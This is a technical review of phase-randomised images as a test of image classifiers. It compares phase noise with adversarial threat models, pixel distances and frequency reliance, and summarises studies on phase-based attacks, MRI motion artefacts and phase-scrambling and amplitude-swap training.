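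The contrast and phase steps aren't matched in how much signal they leave, and the right match depends on how the phases were blended. At 25% coherence, for example, blending along the shorter arc would leave as much signal as a contrast of about 15%, but blending the raw phase values would leave only as much as a contrast of about 4.5%, close to the 4% step. Comparing the two kinds of damage therefore requires first calculating the surviving signal from the images. There is also no version with independent noise, so the recordings can't separate masking from a special effect of phase.

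Four scenes are too few to support general conclusions about photographs. The people in the scanner watched for changes in a small dot or for repeated images rather than categorising the scenes, and each image stayed on screen for two seconds, ten times as long as in the recognition experiments. Even if a network predicted their brain activity well, that would not show which cues it uses. Gifford and colleagues note that their method tests a network's features together with a fitted formula that gives each feature a weight. The formula may give weight to features that contribute little when the network names an object.

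## Are phase-randomised images a sound threat model?

Phase-randomised images, as vision experiments use them, are not a sound threat model. The phase offsets are random, so a good average score is little evidence of how a model performs in the worst case. The noise levels that make images hard for people to recognise also change a picture far more than researchers normally allow an attacker to. Researchers can instead choose the offsets that cause the most errors, but this works only for small offsets, because large ones can turn a picture of one object into a picture of another. Phase noise is more useful as a stress test, since model scores can be compared with human scores.

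### What a threat model specifies

A threat model defines the changes to the input that an adversary or environment may make and against which a developer claims robustness. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) says a threat model should cover the adversary's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The paper argues that without one, either no experiment could contradict a claim of robustness or almost any experiment could.

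In a threat model for phase noise, the adversary's goal might be to make the model give any wrong label. The adversary can shift the phase of every grating by up to ±Φ but can't change the amplitudes. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the adversary knows everything about the model, since developers can't count on keeping a defence secret, but random phase noise uses no knowledge of the model.

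If L is the model's loss (a measure of how wrong its answer is), y the correct label and x_δ the picture after phase offsets δ, the worst-case loss is

average over pictures of [max L(x_δ, y), over all offsets with |δ| ≤ Φ]

An ordinary phase-noise score measures average performance over random phase offsets, not the worst case. Carlini and colleagues illustrate the difference with a system that fails once in a billion trials. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an adversary searches for one deliberately.

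If the disturbance comes from the environment instead of an attacker, an average may be enough, provided the environment produces offsets like those in the test.

### How far phase noise moves a picture

Researchers usually limit an adversary by the distance between the original picture and the altered one, which is the square root of the sum of squared differences over all pixel values. The expected squared difference under phase noise is 2(1 − s) times the squared norm of the picture about its mean, so

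distance ≈ √(2(1 − s)) · σ√D

where D is the number of pixel values and σ their standard deviation. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the square root of this is 388. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.2, the norm is 77.6. The matched contrast loss moves the same picture by (1 − s) · 77.6.

| Phase noise | Surviving signal s | Distance with phase noise | Distance with matched contrast loss |
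|---|---|---|---|
| ±4° | 0.999 | 3 | 0.1 |
| ±30° | 0.95 | 23 | 3 |
| ±60° | 0.83 | 46 | 13 |
| ±90° | 0.64 | 66 | 28 |
| ±120° | 0.41 | 84 | 46 |
| ±180° | 0 | 110 | 78 |

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) give distances to compare with these, for pictures of the same size. A common limit in adversarial training is 3, which phase noise reaches at about ±4°. They estimate that people's recognition is stable under random changes of up to 30, which phase noise reaches at ±39°. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, so phase noise of ±90° moves a picture about half as far as replacing it with another photograph.

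These are expected distances for random offsets. An adversary could push every offset to its limit, which moves each grating by 2 sin(Φ/2) times its amplitude. The limit would have to be about ±2.2° to keep every choice of offsets within a distance of 3.

A large distance doesn't always mean a large visible change. If neighbouring pixels have a correlation of 0.95, shifting the example picture sideways by one pixel moves it a distance of about 25, although nobody would notice. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that distance limits match real threats poorly. The limits are meant to make it safe to assume that the correct label stays the same. The distances for strong phase noise are too large for that assumption, so only human data can show whether the object is still recognisable.

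### Random offsets and chosen offsets

A linear approximation shows how much more harm chosen phase offsets can do than random ones. Suppose shifting the phase of grating k by a small amount δₖ changes the model's score for the correct class by gₖδₖ. Independent random offsets, drawn uniformly between −Φ and Φ, partly cancel, and their total effect has a standard deviation of Φ · √(Σgₖ²/3). An adversary with the same limit can shift every grating by Φ in the direction that lowers the score, for a total drop of Φ · Σ|gₖ|. If all n gratings affect the score equally, this drop is √(3n) times the standard deviation for random offsets.

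A 224 by 224 pixel picture has about 25,000 independent phases, so the factor is about 270. Chosen offsets of ±0.04° would then lower the score by about one standard deviation of the change caused by random offsets within ±10°. The factor is smaller in a real model because some gratings matter more than others, and the approximation breaks down for large offsets.

Tan and colleagues measured how much of an ordinary attack's effect comes from changes to the phases. They attacked small CIFAR-10 pictures by changing each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. They then swapped amplitudes between each clean picture and its attacked version, and tested a ResNet-18 with ordinary training on all the resulting pictures.

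| Picture | Errors |
|---|---|
| Clean | 5.2% |
| Clean phases, attacked amplitudes | 37.8% |
| Attacked phases, clean amplitudes | 76.4% |
| Attacked phases and amplitudes | 99.9% |

The full attack moves a picture by at most 1.7. Random phase noise of about ±16° would move a CIFAR-10 picture equally far if its pixel values had a standard deviation of 0.2, and 99% of the signal would survive. The attacked phases therefore caused errors in most pictures even though the overall change was small. An attack designed to change only the phases might be more effective, because this one optimised phases and amplitudes together.

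Attacks on phase alone exist. *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (2025) treats changes to phase, amplitude and pixels as separate attacks, optimising each to cause errors while keeping the pixel difference from the original image small.

*PhaseAT* (Sharshar, Hanif and colleagues, 2026) trains networks on images with chosen phase offsets. The method calculates how the loss would change with the phase of each grating, shifts the phases in the direction that increases the loss, and caps each offset at a fixed limit. After five such steps, the network trains on the resulting image together with the clean one. The method changes brightness but not colour, and it makes the largest shifts to the phases that most affect the loss.

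The researchers trained networks to classify microscope images of tissue from four hospitals, then tested them on images from a fifth. Average accuracy was 77.9% with ordinary training, 81.9% with random phase offsets and 85.7% with chosen ones. Random offsets therefore gave about half the improvement that chosen offsets did. The comparison is imperfect because the two kinds of offset had the same limit but may have changed the images by different amounts. Accuracy fell to 56.5% when the chosen offsets moved all phases by equal steps instead of moving the most influential ones furthest, so training with chosen offsets can also be less accurate than ordinary training.

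These figures are for unaltered images from new hospitals, so they don't show how well the networks would resist a phase attack. Sharshar and colleagues also think hospitals' images differ mainly in their amplitudes. Phase offsets can thus be useful in training even if they don't resemble the changes the network will encounter in use.

### When the correct answer changes

An adversary with a large enough phase budget can change what a picture shows. Suppose the adversary takes a picture of a dog and moves each phase as far as allowed towards the corresponding phase in a picture of a cat. If the two pictures are unrelated, the required shifts are spread evenly between −180° and +180°. The result's correlation with the original dog picture is

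(sin Φ)/π + (1 − Φ/π) · cos Φ

and its correlation with a version that has all of the cat's phases is

(Φ + sin Φ)/π

with Φ in radians. At ±60° both correlations are 0.61. At ±90° the correlation with the dog has fallen to 0.32 and the correlation with the cat version has risen to 0.82. Since people usually name the picture that supplied the phases in an amplitude-phase swap, they would probably call this picture a cat. A model that did the same would be right, but the test would count its answer as an error.

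Random phase noise within ±90° is a reasonable test because it doesn't favour any other object and people still recognise many of the pictures. A worst-case test with the same limit makes no sense.

Even smaller changes can alter what people see. Gaziv and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to find changes of size 30 that would disrupt recognition. People saw each changed image for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal. About 90% of their answers didn't match the original category. When the changes were designed to produce a particular wrong answer, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Changes of the same size made using an ordinary network had little effect.

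So people also tolerate random changes much better than chosen ones. The experiment altered pixels freely, so it doesn't show whether phase changes alone could have the same effect. In the example picture, every phase change within ±22° stays within a distance of 30. A worst-case phase test should therefore either use a limit of a few degrees or have people confirm that the attacked pictures still show the original object.

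Random phase offsets of up to ±180° leave no object to recognise, so it doesn't matter if a model misclassifies the image. A model that still classifies it correctly is probably using the amplitude spectrum. Whether the model's confidence falls as the object disappears would be a more informative measure than its accuracy.

Networks can be very confident about meaningless pictures. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) used pictures that other researchers had generated to fool a network, which labelled them with more than 99% confidence. When people chose among four labels that all fitted a picture's superficial features, they agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Because these pictures were designed to produce high confidence, the network's confidence in them doesn't show that networks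 are equally sure about phase-randomised photographs.

### Which real disturbances resemble phase noise?

Patient movement during a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan is the closest match to phase randomisation among the disturbances these sources describe. The scanner records the Fourier transform of the image directly, one line of frequencies at a time. If the patient moves between lines, their phases become inconsistent. According to the *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of AI-driven MRI Motion Artifact Detection and Correction* (2025), regular movements such as breathing produce ghost copies of the body, while irregular ones produce diffuse noise. *FRNET* (2019), which presents a network that separates the brain from the skull in infant scans, simulated movement by adding random phase shifts to the lines of raw data.

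But these phase shifts follow a pattern that phase noise lacks. A sideways movement changes the phases of fine gratings more than those of coarse ones, and all the gratings that the scanner records in one line reflect roughly the same movement. Phase noise instead gives each grating an independent offset from the same range. A realistic test for medical scans would apply the shifts line by line.

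Some sensors produce complex numbers, so phase is part of the input. *Perturbing the Phase* (2026) describes attacks that change these phases but not the magnitudes. People would find such changes hard to notice because the phase data are usually very noisy. Rotating a number x by an angle δ moves it by 2|x| · sin(|δ|/2), so an attack that may move each number by at most ε can rotate numbers smaller than ε/2 by any angle, but larger ones only by a limited angle. These phases belong to individual measurements, whereas Fourier phases belong to gratings that span a photograph. The same rule could still be applied to an attack on Fourier phases, where it would limit how far the attack could shift the strong, coarse gratings, which ±Φ shifts as much as any others.

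Common damage to photographs does not closely resemble phase noise. Low contrast and Gaussian blur do not change the phases, a sideways camera movement shifts them without breaking up edges, and random pixel noise disturbs them mainly at high frequencies.

Noise with the same amplitude spectrum as a real disturbance isn't necessarily a good substitute for it. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) measured how simulated fog changes the amplitudes of CIFAR-10 pictures, then trained a network on random noise with the same average spectrum, which was in effect fog with its phases randomised. This made the network worse at recognising objects in fog, with accuracy falling from 96.1% to 90.9% in the lightest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% in the thickest.

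### Which frequencies do networks depend on?

Ordinary phase noise affects all frequencies at once, so it can't show where a model is vulnerable. Yin and colleagues investigated this in 2019 by adding one grating at a time to pictures, always with the same strength, and recording the errors. Networks with ordinary training were highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Training with random pixel noise made them more robust at high frequencies but less robust at the lowest. The same trade-off appeared in their accuracy on damaged CIFAR-10 pictures:

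| Damage | Ordinary training | Training with pixel noise |
|---|---|---|
| Grainy (shot) noise | 67.7% | 92.3% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 79.1% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% |
| Low contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% |

A good phase-noise score is weak evidence of robustness at high frequencies, because phase noise follows the image's spectrum. In an ideal 1/f image of 224 by 224 pixels, phase noise has only about a seventh of its power in the highest octave, compared with about three-quarters for white noise.

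Some of the gratings that Yin's group added reduced a network's ImageNet accuracy to below 10%, although people could still see what the pictures showed. These gratings had a norm of 24. Even if each colour channel received the full amount, the total distance would be about 42. Random phase noise reaches that distance at about ±54° in the example picture, where 86% of the signal remains. A single well-chosen grating can therefore be far more damaging than its distance suggests.

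Yin's group also found that adversarial changes were spread evenly over all frequencies for a network with ordinary training, but were mostly low-frequency for an adversarially trained network. Removing fine detail is therefore not a reliable defence, since an attacker can use the coarse gratings instead.

Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, used noise limited to one octave of spatial frequency at a time to compare networks with people. Fourteen people and 76 networks sorted low-contrast greyscale pictures into 16 categories. For each of seven octaves, the researchers found the noise strength that reduced accuracy to 50%, then fitted a bell curve to the results. A viewer's "channel", as they define it, is the range of frequencies in which noise reduces accuracy most.

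The human channel was one octave wide, centred between 28 and 56 cycles per image. The networks' channels ranged from 2.3 octaves for a vision transformer to almost 6 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. These widths are rough because the researchers tested only four noise strengths. But every network's channel was at least twice as wide as the human one, so noise that people can ignore may mislead a network.

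In a series of ResNet-50 networks that differed only in the strength of adversarial training, stronger training raised accuracy under attack but also widened the channel, moving it further from the human width. Training that protects a network from adversarial attack can therefore make it more vulnerable to other kinds of change.

Ordinary phase noise might not reveal this difference in channel width between people and networks. It gives every octave the same signal-to-noise ratio, so a viewer with a wide channel takes in more noise but also more of the image. Restricting the phase offsets to one octave at a time would be a better test.

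### Steering networks with selective scrambling

Subramanian and colleagues suggested that networks with narrower, more human-like channels might be more robust. But their evidence was correlational, and among adversarially trained networks, those with wider channels resisted attacks better.

Shao, Ren and colleagues tested this directly in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (May 2026), using phase scrambling to change which frequencies networks rely on. They started with networks they had trained both to classify pictures and to match activity in human visual areas. Networks that matched higher visual areas resisted attacks better and relied more on the human channel, as measured by the share of an attack's power that fell within it. Across these networks and the controls, the rank correlation between this share and the gain in robustness was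 0.98.

The researchers then trained ResNet-18 networks on 50 ImageNet classes, without brain data. They replaced 30% or 50% of the training pictures with versions in which only some frequencies kept their phases. To make these, they blended original and random phases using the weighted mean phase method, giving the original phases a weight near 1 in the frequency range they wanted the network to use and near 0 elsewhere. The amplitudes stayed the same, so the other frequencies were still present but contained little information about where edges were.

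The networks did come to rely more on the chosen frequencies, but this gave them little protection:

- Keeping only the human channel intact made networks less robust than ordinary training did. Scrambling more of the training pictures made this worse.
- Keeping low frequencies intact gave small gains or none, even though it changed the networks' reliance on frequency much more than the brain data had.
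- Training on a mixture of pictures with an intact human channel and pictures with intact frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image also reduced robustness.

The researchers also scrambled only one frequency range at a time. Scrambling the human channel lowered robustness, but scrambling the frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image lowered it more, so the human channel is not especially important for resisting attacks.

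Shao and colleagues conclude that reliance on these frequencies is probably a by-product of more brain-like processing, not the main source of its robustness. In most cases, the steered networks' internal responses were no more similar to brain activity than those of ordinary networks. The networks trained with intact low frequencies had the same proportion of altered pictures as those trained on scrambled ones, yet did at least as well as ordinary networks. This is evidence against the objection that training on fewer intact pictures itself reduces robustness. All the steered networks used one small design, so larger models may respond differently.

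Blurring a model's input can make its errors more like people's, but these experiments give little reason to expect that favouring the right frequencies will protect a model much against attacks. They also show that phase scrambling is useful for changing which frequencies a network relies on. Removing the unwanted frequencies instead of scrambling them changed the networks' reliance less precisely and did not improve their robustness.

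### Training on adversarial amplitudes

Tan and colleagues kept all frequencies but treated amplitude and phase differently. Their method, Adversarial Amplitude Swap, attacks each training picture and then exchanges amplitudes between the clean and attacked versions. The network trains on one of the two mixtures instead of the attacked picture. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Training pictures | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on damaged pictures |
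|---|---|---|---|
| Fully attacked | 82.8% | 44.4% | 78.9% |
| Attacked phases, clean amplitudes | 87.4% | 46.3% | 83.8% |
| Attacked amplitudes, clean phases | 89.1% | 50.1% | 85.7% |

According to the researchers, the network learns to depend on phase because attacked amplitudes keep changing during training while the clean phases stay the same. The gain under attack is larger than the roughly 2 percentage points that Chen's group got by adding ordinary swaps to adversarial training, though the two groups used different attacks and networks. Both mixtures are also milder than a full attack, which may be another reason for the higher clean accuracy, but that can't easily explain why the mildest of the three also gave the best protection.

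The network's accuracy was 50.1% against an attack that takes 20 small steps and 74.6% against a simpler, single-step attack, so a stronger attack could lower it further. Carlini and colleagues advise researchers to design new attacks for each defence, because standard settings may work poorly against it. The swap is a promising training method, but its worst-case protection remains uncertain until someone tests it with attacks designed for it.

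### Using phase noise as a stress test

One practical advantage of phase noise over an adversarial attack is that researchers can test people and any number of models on exactly the same images. An adversarial image depends on the model used to make it. Researchers can't calculate the worst-case image for a person in the same way, so Gaziv's group had to use a network as a stand-in.

Carlini and colleagues argue that even comparisons between people and machines need some estimate of how vulnerable a model is in the worst case. Phase noise can't provide that estimate, but it can show whether a model loses accuracy faster than people do when a known fraction of the picture survives. Human scores are available for tasks with two categories and with 16. If a model scores much lower than people under the same conditions, it has a weakness, whether or not an attacker would ever exploit it.

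The results are easier to interpret if researchers report the surviving signal and exclude levels near ±180° from any average. With 16 categories, the most useful range is roughly ±60° to ±120°, where people make errors but still recognise many objects.

Testing each picture with several random draws would also show how much the outcome depends on chance. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of draws. If it always fails on the same tenth of the pictures, an attacker who can try ten draws per picture will succeed on 10% of pictures. If every picture instead has an independent 10% chance of failure on each draw, the attacker will succeed on about 65% of pictures, even though the model's average score is the same.
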